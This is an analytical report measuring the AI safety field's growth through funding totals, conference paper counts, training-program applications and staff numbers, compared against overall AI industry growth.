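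Technical grants may have done worse. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding those for testing AI systems, fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. These figures exaggerate the decline in technical funding because they leave out testing, which received 68% of the technical money in 2024. The analysis also sorted grants mostly by their titles and used a database that omits some of the foundation's work.

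Funding losses and a shortage of grantmakers could explain the stall even if ChatGPT impressed donors. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) reports that the foundation's available assets fell by half, then recovered half of the loss, and that FTX's collapse left a large gap in funding for work on AI risks. The foundation also had too few staff to assess grants, with only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety in September 2023. Peter Favaloro, who later worked on the same grants, agreed that the shortage had held them back, but added that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

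*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cites about 600 applications to one new grant program in 2023 and about 500 to another. Both programs funded a relatively low share of their applications.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government announced £100 million (roughly $125 million) for a taskforce on advanced AI models, more than all the main funds gave that year. An industry group that included OpenAI and Google announced a $10 million safety fund in October, and OpenAI announced its own $10 million program in December. If all this money is counted in 2023, funding reached a record that year instead of declining. But the taskforce had a wider remit than the private funds, and it did not receive or spend the whole sum in 2023. The stall was therefore in private giving, and it appears only if the government's money is left out or counted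 when it was spent.

Funding accelerated most clearly in 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, doubled its commitments in 2025, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, more than doubled the money it directed, to over $60 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projects that other funders will also contribute substantially to growth in 2026. The combined giving of the nine listed funders with figures for both years is expected to rise from about $540 million to $1.8 billion. Without Coefficient Giving, the increase is from about $140 million to $780 million.

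Those 2026 figures are rough. The bulletin reached $350 million for Longview by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. Its $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which reported no such grants in 2025, is also an estimate. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, but the double counting the bulletin describes is too small to explain the increase. The increase began more than two years after ChatGPT, during the period of reasoning models and coding agents, and Coefficient Giving gives the rise of such agents as one of its reasons for moving faster.

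## Published papers by year

Counting papers avoids some of the problems with counting staff and money. Each paper has a publication date, so nobody has to estimate past totals from present ones, and researchers can compare the number of safety papers with the total at the same conferences. But someone has to decide which papers are about safety.

The most detailed yearly count is the 2026 conference survey, which covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general work on capabilities.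 It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

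The number of safety papers rose every year, but slowly at first. The conferences accepted only five more in 2021, the first full year after GPT-3, than in 2020. In 2024 the number more than tripled to 370, well above the earlier trend. The conferences' own growth explains little of this increase. If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2023 level, there would have been about 136 safety papers in 2024. Since then the share has risen by about two percentage points a year.

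The timing of the jump fits a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers submit papers to these conferences roughly half a year before the meeting, and the ICLR 2023 deadline passed before the release, so 2024 was the first year in which every paper was submitted well after it. The timing would also fit a response to other events of early 2023.

### A second count

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025 to study how safety research treats harm to Black communities. They found that none of the safety abstracts named such communities. The ten conferences are the survey's three, another general AI conference, three on language processing, and three on the ethics and social effects of AI.

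They classified the papers in two stages. A language model first screened every title and abstract, keeping any doubtful ones. A second pass removed papers that treated safety or ethics only as a side note, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

| Year | Safety papers in the conference survey | Safety papers in Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
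| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |

In both counts, the sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024. Silva and Oduro found more papers because they covered more conferences, but the shares are close.

AI ethics stayed between about 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, although its yearly total rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences grew. Safety overtook it in 2025. Researchers therefore seem to have turned to safety in particular, rather than to concerns about AI in general.

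The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 59% of the papers in the second count come from the survey's three conferences. Both studies also used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, so they could easily share the same mistakes. Silva and Oduro checked their work with Gemma 4, a model from another family, and its decisions about whether to keep a paper after the first stage matched DeepSeek's for 98% of papers. The models' answers on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper matched only 85% of the time, and they would often have matched by chance, since most papers passed this test.

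From 2020 to 2025, safety's share grew about ninefold in the conference survey and thirteenfold in the second count. The growth figures differ mainly because the survey starts at 0.7% and the second count at 0.5%.

The studies also differ on which topics the early papers covered. In the conference survey, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model from being fooled by inputs designed to mislead it. In Silva and Oduro's count, more than half of the 2020 papers were about how models work internally. One likely reason for the difference is that Silva and Oduro classify robustness research on narrow image-recognition systems as reliability work. There were so few papers that a rule like this can substantially change the mix of topics for a whole year.

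A broader definition of safety changes the number of papers much more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 by searching for keywords and having a language model check the results. They counted work on robustness, verification and estimating a model's uncertainty as safety. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, and found that the first stage of their own classification had put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The two studies agreed far more about which papers were ethics.

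Broad definitions can also make growth look slower. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics on broadly defined safety research, shows that articles with American authors increased 66% between 2019 and 2024, while those with Chinese authors increased 365%. Over the same years, safety papers at the survey's three conferences multiplied by 41. ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023, a year before the jump at the conferences, possibly because its collection includes preprints, which researchers post before formal review.

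### The 2010s

The older studies cover the years after the ImageNet result. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three publication databases for work from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that the number of papers rose markedly from 2015, and that research on interpreting and explaining AI systems contributed the most to the rise. Papers on AI policy were rare until 2018.

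This growth was in AI safety broadly defined. Common keywords in the papers included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, established techniques that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, which found growth from 2016, also used a broad definition. Their search ended on November 1, 2023, too early to show the jump at the conferences.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, give a better idea of why the growth came when it did. They used a map of science that groups papers by their citations, and identified eight groups, totaling 15,197 papers, on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, an AI system works out its goal from human behavior or feedback instead of receiving a fixed one.

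The robustness groups contained almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from around 2017. Their two most-cited papers, from 2014 and 2015, introduced adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a neural network to misidentify them. In one case, a network labeled an altered image of a school bus as an ostrich.

Adversarial examples exposed a flaw in deep neural networks, the kind of system that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The flaw became an urgent research problem only once people wanted to use such networks. Research on adversarial examples therefore followed the capability milestone that created its subject, though the number of papers did not take off until about five years after the ImageNet result.

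Interpretability research also grew fast in the late 2010s, and its most-cited paper, from 2014, showed a way to see what image-recognition networks were doing inside. But Toner and Acharya suggest another possible cause for the field's strength in Europe, a privacy law the European Union adopted in 2016. The law seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, which may have encouraged researchers to work on explaining AI systems.

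The number of reward learning papers grew more gradually. The authors link this to steadier interest in robotics, where much of the research took place, and note that many of the papers had little to do with safety.

A separate group of 1,268 publications, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, covered AI risk and the future of AI. It grew steadily from 2010, with no reported change of pace after ImageNet. It is the closest group to AI safety in the narrow sense, although Toner and Acharya judged only about 41% of it relevant. During the 2010s, writing about AI risk seems to have grown at its own rate while technical work on robustness followed deep learning.

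### What conferences miss

Much of the narrow field's research never appears at a major conference. Riedel and Deibel built a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They left out papers that people would probably have written even without this concern, and still found 92 technical papers from 2019 in traditional formats, such as journal articles, conference papers and preprints. The conference survey found nine safety papers that year.

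Blog posts, workshop papers and company reports are missing too. The survey describes itself as a measure of how safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the whole safety field. Juric and colleagues noted that MIRI, one of the field's two founding institutes, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. A count of papers can therefore make the institute appear to be shrinking when it is only publishing less.

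Conference counts miss work that changes the apparent timing of the field's growth. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) counted articles on the Alignment Forum and on arXiv, a preprint server. The annual total rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Some of this increase reflects the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018, which gave people a new place to post. Still, the research community was already writing far more before ChatGPT's release, in years when the three conferences never accepted more than 48 safety papers.

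These alternative counts also have gaps. Riedel and Deibel found that technical papers from safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. With other organizations included, the count fell less, from 92 to 82, and with blog posts added, it rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic and delays in finding new papers as possible causes of the drop, but neither cause explained why papers on governance and strategy had not also fallen.

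Kirchner and colleagues also saw a sharp drop in preprints after 2019, which they traced to having started with a collection from 2020 and added later papers by hand, missing many recent ones. When they trained a classifier to find the missing papers, they saw that preprints had grown as fast as forum posts. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the fall in Riedel and Deibel's database is also due to papers being found late.

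Conference papers also underrepresent some of the topics that safety organizations consider most important. Of the 2,328 papers in the conference survey, only nine dealt with control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Another 34 dealt with scheming and deception by AI systems, and three with biological risks, compared with 657 on interpretability.

### Who wrote the new papers

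The conference survey also searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and used a language model to confirm each match. The share of papers with a tie to a listed group fell from 56% (five of nine) in 2019 to 16% in 2026.

Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the safety organizations. The list of those organizations included Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so safety work at the largest AI companies can't explain this growth. The survey missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but including them would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

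The organizations still published more over time. The training program MATS led 48 papers across all years, more than any other organization on the list. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most common philanthropic funder, appeared in ten.

University researchers can change topic without waiting for a safety organization to hire them or a foundation to fund them. This helps explain why safety papers more than tripled in 2024 even though private giving was flat. Consistent with this, universities make up most of ETO's list of the ten largest producers of safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588.

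Many of the newcomers may not stay in the field. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 78% had written only one of its safety or ethics papers. This doesn't show that they left, since some were students or recent arrivals who had not had time to write another. But the number of papers can grow quickly without a similar increase in the number of people who make safety their career.

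### When everyone studies language models

The definition of a safety paper has also changed as language models have become a common research subject. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, and companies now use it to make chatbots useful.

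*A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post on the history of the field's research directions, reports that arXiv papers on this technique rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. It attributes the rise to the technique becoming standard practice and no longer being a safety topic. A classifier has to label a paper on improving the technique as either safety research or product development. This choice matters because alignment training, the topic that includes such work, accounts for 457 papers in the conference survey, about a fifth of the total.

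Silva and Oduro found a broader shift in the same direction. Work on attacking, defending, testing and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (about 6 papers) to 60% in 2025 (roughly 770). Much of it deals with problems that arrived with chatbots, such as prompts that get a model to break its rules. As with adversarial examples after ImageNet, a new kind of AI system gave researchers new problems to study, whether or not it also made them more worried about catastrophe.

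The abstracts are little help in telling these motives apart. By Silva and Oduro's count, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm. This is unsurprising for interpretability papers, which can explain part of a model without discussing what might go wrong. Agent foundations, the study of how idealized agents reason and pursue goals, is the topic closest to the field's early theoretical work. It had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

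## Public attention and applications to training programs

If AI milestones draw people into the field, applications to training programs should rise well before the number of papers or staff does. Someone impressed or alarmed by a new AI system can read about AI safety the same evening and apply to a program within weeks, while publishing and hiring take longer.

People hear about AI risk, look for more information, apply for training, are accepted or rejected, and in some cases find a job in the field a year or two later. Search volume, news coverage and opinion polls measure the first of these steps. Applications and traffic to career-advice sites measure later ones, so they can't show how many people worried about AI but took no action.

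### Applications to MATS

MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for two or three months. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd recalled that about five people took part in the first program, which had no open applications. The counts below for the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts come from MATS's reports on those cohorts. The later counts come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, MATS's analysis of its selection records. A dash means the figure is missing.

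| Cohort | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 8 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 80 (expected) | 11 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 (approximate offers) | 18 |

ChatGPT did not bring a massive influx of applicants to the summer 2023 round. MATS had advertised more widely than before, including on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In May 2023, with applications still open, it had yet to see a massive influx from these sources. MATS accepted 15% of applicants, down from 33% in summer 2022. Competition for places therefore roughly doubled over the year that included ChatGPT's release, but this could reflect either more applicants or fewer places.

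The next round ran from October 20 to November 17, 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT, and drew slightly fewer applicants. Applications then nearly tripled for summer 2024, which had an April 7 deadline. This is the largest jump in the series, and it fits none of the milestones well. It came too late to be a quick reaction to ChatGPT, and five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. MATS was also planning to support mentors in AI governance after the winter cohort, which would have opened the program to people without a technical background.

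Reasoning models had no obvious effect on applications either. Each winter round drew fewer people than the summer round before it, so a round is best compared with the same season a year earlier. The winter 2024–25 cohort, the first to start after o1, had about twice as many applications as the previous winter's. But much of that increase had already appeared in summer 2024, and in summer 2025 applications grew by 23%, the slowest growth in the series.

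Application growth picked up again to 52% for the summer 2026 cohort. Applications closed on January 18, 2026, when coding agents were already spreading. But MATS had also shortened the form that year so that most people could finish it in one or two hours (MATS, 2026). People who would have abandoned a longer form may account for part of the increase.

Repeat applicants also inflate the total. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. That still leaves about 1,640 newcomers, more than the total for any earlier cohort in the table.

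The analysis of the applicant pool concludes that the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The application counts look more reliable. They grew about 1.8-fold a year between summer 2023 and summer 2025, the same rate Kidd gave in *AI safety undervalues founders*, though Kidd presumably used MATS's records too.

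The summer 2026 cohort applied in January, so it can't show how people responded to that summer's events. The first round that could is winter 2027, with a deadline of September 6, 2026, but the published series ends before it. That round will also be hard to compare with earlier ones because MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three in 2026, which could spread the same number of interested people over more rounds.

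### BlueDot Impact's courses

BlueDot Impact runs part-time online courses that admit many more people than MATS does. Its records start earlier and show that interest was rising before ChatGPT. A predecessor of these courses drew about 260 applications in summer 2021, roughly five times what its organizer had expected. The next round, in January 2022, drew 450, and BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact* reports that 342 of those applicants received offers.

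The series has no application count for the round after ChatGPT's release, which could have been an unusually clean test of the release's effect on applications. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* set a deadline of January 5, 2023, five weeks after the release. According to BlueDot's *Who we are*, the organization did no marketing at the start of 2023 and relied on word of mouth, so advertising could not have caused a jump in applications. The 2023 figure in its *Case for support 2024-2026* is the number of people it trained over the whole year, which was 800.

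The number of people trained depends on how many courses BlueDot can run. During 2023 its capacity rose from one new course every four or five months to one every month. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) explains that the number of facilitators, who lead the discussion groups, usually limited the number of places. By 2026 BlueDot had trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, according to its *Technical AI Safety*. Growth on that scale requires strong demand but doesn't show when that demand arose.

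### Website traffic and advertising

Traffic to the websites of safety and career organizations seems to have followed their own marketing more closely than it followed AI milestones. Jones, who worked at BlueDot, found that its traffic from Google had been very stable for about a year before it improved its website in early 2024. Afterwards the site appeared in search results about 16 times as often, and clicks rose 174%. Jones thought the new website was the likely cause but noted that BlueDot was also running more courses and that interest in AI safety was growing. The stable period covers most of 2023, so any public interest in AI that ChatGPT created did not produce a steady climb in searches that led to BlueDot.

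80,000 Hours saw a similar pattern. Time spent on its website was 50% higher in the second half of 2022 than in the second half of 2020, as its marketing expanded. Before its 2023 data were complete, 80,000 Hours reported that changes in marketing spending had been the best predictor of changes in this measure over the previous couple of years. Neither marketing spending nor time spent on the site was dramatically higher in 2023 than in 2022, even though 2023 was ChatGPT's first full year. When traffic reached a record in one quarter, 80,000 Hours credited its own outreach rather than the heavy media coverage of effective altruism at the time.

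FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released, which makes this evidence harder to interpret. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) described significant disruption, including its chief executive going on leave to run the group it belonged to. It also regretted presenting Bankman-Fried as a model for one of its recommended careers. Damage to the reputation of effective altruism could have hidden a rise in interest in AI. Later traffic isn't a consistent measure either, because 80,000 Hours has narrowed its main focus to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

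Organizations can also attract applications by advertising. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones reported that BlueDot spent about £76 on LinkedIn advertisements for each application the advertisements brought in, and £228 for each applicant accepted. A larger advertising budget could therefore increase applications in a year without an AI capability milestone.

Most applicants for BlueDot's March 2024 course came through people they knew or organizations they trusted. Recommendations accounted for about 51% of applications and 60% of accepted participants, while web searches accounted for 8% of each. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of the course on LessWrong and 58% of those who came from 80,000 Hours, compared with 14% of those from LinkedIn advertisements. Public excitement about a new AI system may therefore take a while to affect the course, because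 it first has to reach the people who recommend the course.

### Why more applicants need not mean more researchers

Places at MATS doubled between summer 2023 and summer 2026, while applications rose almost fivefold. Funding and mentors' time determined the number of places. In winter 2023–24, for example, MATS cut participants' pay from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it take 63 people instead of about 45. A cohort of 45 would have been a quarter smaller than the previous summer's, although applications had fallen by only 7%.

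The following winter, 87 researchers applied to be MATS mentors. They asked for 223 participants in total, but MATS expected to have places for only 80. For summer 2025, MATS heard from 115 prospective mentors and ended up with 57, according to its *Summer 2025*.

A brief peak in attention can pass without changing the size of the field. Suppose a program has 60 places and usually gets 450 applications. After a milestone it gets 1,500, and by the next round it is back to 450. If its budget doesn't change, it admits 60 people every time. If three quarters of them go on to work in AI safety, each round adds 45 people. The program may choose better people in the round with 1,500 applicants, but the peak wouldn't be visible in a graph of staff numbers.

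The peak would affect staff numbers if funders paid for more places before interest faded, or if rejected applicants entered the field another way. Some also reapply, as the 569 returning applicants for summer 2026 did. A program that expands a year or two after a milestone can therefore still recruit people the milestone attracted, and the growth will seem to date from the expansion.

### From training to jobs

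BlueDot judged from applications that 18 of the 342 people it admitted to its course in January 2022 were already working on AI safety. By 2024 it counted 123, more than a third of the group, based on an alumni survey and searches of their online profiles. BlueDot was evaluating its own course, so it had a reason to judge the results favorably.

Of the 105 additional people, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot believes the course helped them enter the field sooner. The other 20 had not expressed that interest, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

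All 342 people had applied about ten months before ChatGPT's release. Those who found jobs in 2023 would appear in a head count as growth after ChatGPT, although they were interested in the field before it. ChatGPT may still have made employers or funders keener to hire or fund them.

The share of participants who find safety jobs seems to have fallen as the courses have grown. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni had full-time safety jobs, which is less than a tenth of the 10,000 people trained. The real decline is probably smaller than it looks, because recent participants have had less time to change careers and the two figures may define a safety job differently.

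MATS reports much higher shares. In late 2025 it reported that 80% of the people who had finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and in 2026 it reported 75% for those who had finished before 2026. These figures are MATS's own and describe people it selected from a far larger number of applicants. Many participants were also already on their way into the field. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, 24% expected that without MATS they would have been doing alignment research on their own, and another 13% expected that they would have been doing it with a mentor.

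Even good training doesn't guarantee a job. At the growth rates Kidd gave in 2025, MATS would have more than ten times as many applicants after four years, but the field would have fewer than two and a half times as many working researchers. Some teams have grown much faster than the field. In the podcast interview, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. Hiring managers also told MATS that they had money and open positions but could not find enough people who met their standards.

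In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that the field had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. It also found that AI automation was making the problem worse by raising the standard new researchers had to meet. Progress in AI can therefore attract more applicants while making it harder for them to get hired.

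## Growth of AI safety against growth of AI itself

AI safety's share of conference papers has risen severalfold, so the growth of AI as a whole doesn't fully explain the growth in safety papers. A bigger AI industry attracts more researchers and more money, and some of both will go to safety even if nobody has become more worried about it, but that alone would keep safety's share about the same from year to year. For staff and money, whether safety has grown faster than AI depends on which part of AI it is compared with.

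### Staff

McAleese's fitted curve shows the number of technical safety staff growing 21% a year. A commenter on his 2025 count pointed out that AI companies had grown much faster. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. At 21% a year, the safety field would roughly double in those four years while OpenAI grew tenfold, so the field's size relative to OpenAI would fall by almost four fifths.

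The 21% figure is probably too low, because McAleese's method overstates the numbers for the early years. In his two direct counts, technical safety staff grew 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, and all safety staff grew 40% a year. Both rates are still far below OpenAI's.

Figures for company staff are unreliable too. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post that relied mainly on market research firms, put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees, with the number doubling every year. Media reports collected by Epoch AI imply slower growth for OpenAI (1.7-fold a year) but faster growth for Anthropic (threefold instead of 2.4-fold). Later reporting supports the lower numbers for OpenAI. According to AI Scroll's *OpenAI Doubles Down*, which cites the Financial Times, the company had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

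Two other measures cover more of the AI workforce. One is the number of papers at the three main machine learning conferences, which roughly tracks the size of the research community. The other is the share of LinkedIn members who count as AI talent, from Stanford HAI's yearly collection of AI statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff (fitted curve) | 2010–2025 | 21% |
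| Technical safety staff (two counts) | 2022–2025 | 26% |
| All safety staff (two counts) | 2022–2025 | 40% |
| OpenAI staff | 2021–2025 | 78% |
| Anthropic staff | to 2025 | 140–200% |
| Google DeepMind staff | to 2025 | 40% |
| Accepted papers at three conferences | 2022–2025 | 35% |
| AI talent's share of LinkedIn members | 2019–2025 | 10–14% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most successful companies in AI, so almost any field would seem to grow slowly compared with them. Safety grew roughly as fast as the wider research community. Its total staff grew 40% a year, or about 28% excluding people at organizations missing from McAleese's first list, while accepted papers grew 35%. The commenter guessed that capabilities research as a whole grew at a similar rate of 30–40%.

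Safety seems to have grown faster than the broadly defined AI workforce, though the LinkedIn figures make the gap look too large. They measure AI talent as a share of members, so if LinkedIn's membership was growing, the number of AI specialists grew faster than the share. However, the 10–14% figure comes from the 15 countries where the share rose most, so growth in a typical country was slower.

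Many of the people AI companies hire don't build AI. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Job postings show which roles a company wants to fill rather than who already works there, but the change suggests that total staff is becoming a worse measure of how many people work on AI capabilities.

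Safety's share of a company's staff can therefore fall while its share of researchers rises. Suppose a company has 300 employees, including 100 researchers, 15 of whom work on safety. It then grows to 3,000 employees, including 400 researchers, 80 of whom work on safety. Safety's share of staff has fallen from 5% to under 3%, but its share of researchers has risen from 15% to 20%.

Similarly, across the whole field from 2022 to 2025, safety's share of conference papers rose while the number of safety staff didn't keep up with total staff at the leading companies. This was partly because universities produced many of the new papers and the companies were hiring salespeople.

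The safety share of staff inside AI companies would be a fairer test, but no consistent data track it over time. Mentat reports that the safety staff in Olson's 2026 column made up about 3.4% of the workforce at four companies. McAleese's narrower 2025 count would be under 1% of the staff at three of them.

*How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates the safety share of each company's research over time, rather than of its staff, by using a language model to classify the titles of research outputs. But it uses website posts for OpenAI and Anthropic and an index of papers for DeepMind. According to the post, the index probably reflects researchers' time better, so even careful classification can't make the three companies' shares directly comparable.

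### Money from 2014 to 2024

By the usual comparison, AI safety funding appears to have gained on AI spending. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* reports that capital spending on AI data centers passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times its 2015 level. That implies a little over $20 billion in 2015, when AI Impacts put safety spending at $3.28 million, or about $1 for every $6,000 spent on data centers. In 2024, using the $111 million of grants in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, safety received $1 for every $1,800. Safety funding grew 34-fold over the period, so its ratio to data center spending more than tripled.

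The 2015 safety figure covers spending, including on researchers at companies, while the 2024 figure covers only grants. Adding McAleese's estimate for company teams would change the 2024 ratio to about 1 in 1,400.

The data center figures are a bigger problem because they cover buildings and chips that companies use to serve customers as well as to do research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how safety research compares with research on making AI more capable.

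The 2015 figure of $20 billion also seems too high for AI alone. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $31 billion on all capital projects a decade earlier. The $20 billion is about two thirds of that, and large language models did not yet exist. Much of the $20 billion probably went to ordinary cloud computing.

If less than 30% of the $20 billion in data center spending in 2015 was really for AI, safety's share has fallen since then instead of tripling. At 30%, or about $6 billion, the share would have been the same in 2015 as in 2024.

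Corporate investment in AI companies avoids this problem because it excludes ordinary data centers. Stanford HAI adds up acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding rounds and public share offerings. The table compares these totals with AI Impacts' spending estimates for 2014 to 2016 and McAleese's totals for the main safety funds from 2022.

| Year | Safety money ($ millions) | Corporate AI investment ($ billions) | AI dollars per safety dollar |
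|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 19.0 | 10,900 |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 25.4 | 7,800 |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 33.8 | 5,200 |
| 2022 | 117 | 253.3 | 2,200 |
| 2023 | 80.3 | 201.0 | 2,500 |
| 2024 | 80.8 | 253.0 | 3,100 |

AI safety's share doubled between 2014 and 2016, so growth in AI can't explain all of safety's early growth. The gain was mostly in technical work. In 2016, corporate AI investment rose 33%, while AI Impacts estimated that budgets for AI strategy grew only about 20%.

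Safety's share of AI money was higher again by 2022. The 2016 and 2022 figures come from different safety series, but the later one leaves out company teams, and including them would make the gain larger. The share fell after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. Much of the fall came from the loss of FTX's money. Without FTX, the 2022 ratio would be about 1 in 3,000, close to the 2024 ratio. With or without FTX, the share rose before ChatGPT's release and did not rise in the two years after it.

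### Money in 2025 and 2026

Corporate AI investment more than doubled in 2025, to $582 billion. Coefficient Giving's commitments also doubled that year but fell slightly relative to corporate investment, from about $1 for every $1,500 in 2024 to $1 for every $1,700 in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's commitments grew faster than spending on data centers, however. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $1 for every $1,400 of that spending in 2024 and $1 for every $1,200 in 2025. Its commitments are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, which would be more than $1 for every $800.

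Other sources give similar totals for 2026, although part of the year's spending is still a forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent over $515 billion by the end of September and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) noted that this was nearly three times the level two years earlier.

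Estimates for 2025 vary more. Axios gives $359 billion for four companies, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives almost $500 billion for five. Epoch AI includes new finance leases, which commit a company to future payments for equipment. Using different sources for different years could therefore create an apparent change in safety's share or hide a real one.

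Safety's gain in 2026 is smaller if the comparison uses money spent instead of money promised. Suppose the recipients of Coefficient Giving's grants spend half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next. They would then spend about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026, or $1 for every $1,600 of data center spending in 2025 and $1 for every $1,150 in 2026. Safety spending would still have grown faster than data center spending, which nearly doubled.

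The combined giving of the nine funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* would also rise, from about 1 in 770 in 2025 to 1 in 430 in 2026, though several of the 2026 figures are guesses. These gains came as coding agents spread, and growth in AI spending alone doesn't explain them.

### Two readings of a steady share

AI safety grew about as fast as AI on some measures, such as the number of safety staff compared with the number of AI conference papers. One interpretation is that the milestones did not change the fraction of people entering AI who chose safety, and that the safety field grew because more people were entering AI.

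The other reading is that keeping a steady share of a booming industry is itself a response, because AI companies did not grow at a constant rate. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 375 in February 2023, then more than doubled to 770 by the end of that year, according to The Information. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 in 2023. To keep its share of an industry growing like that, a safety organization would also have to start recruiting much faster and find the funding for it.

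The right reading depends on what would have happened if nobody had reacted to the milestones. For papers, a steady share is a reasonable default, because new students and researchers spread out over the available topics, so most topics grow with the conferences. AI ethics papers followed this pattern, but safety papers grew much faster than the conferences.

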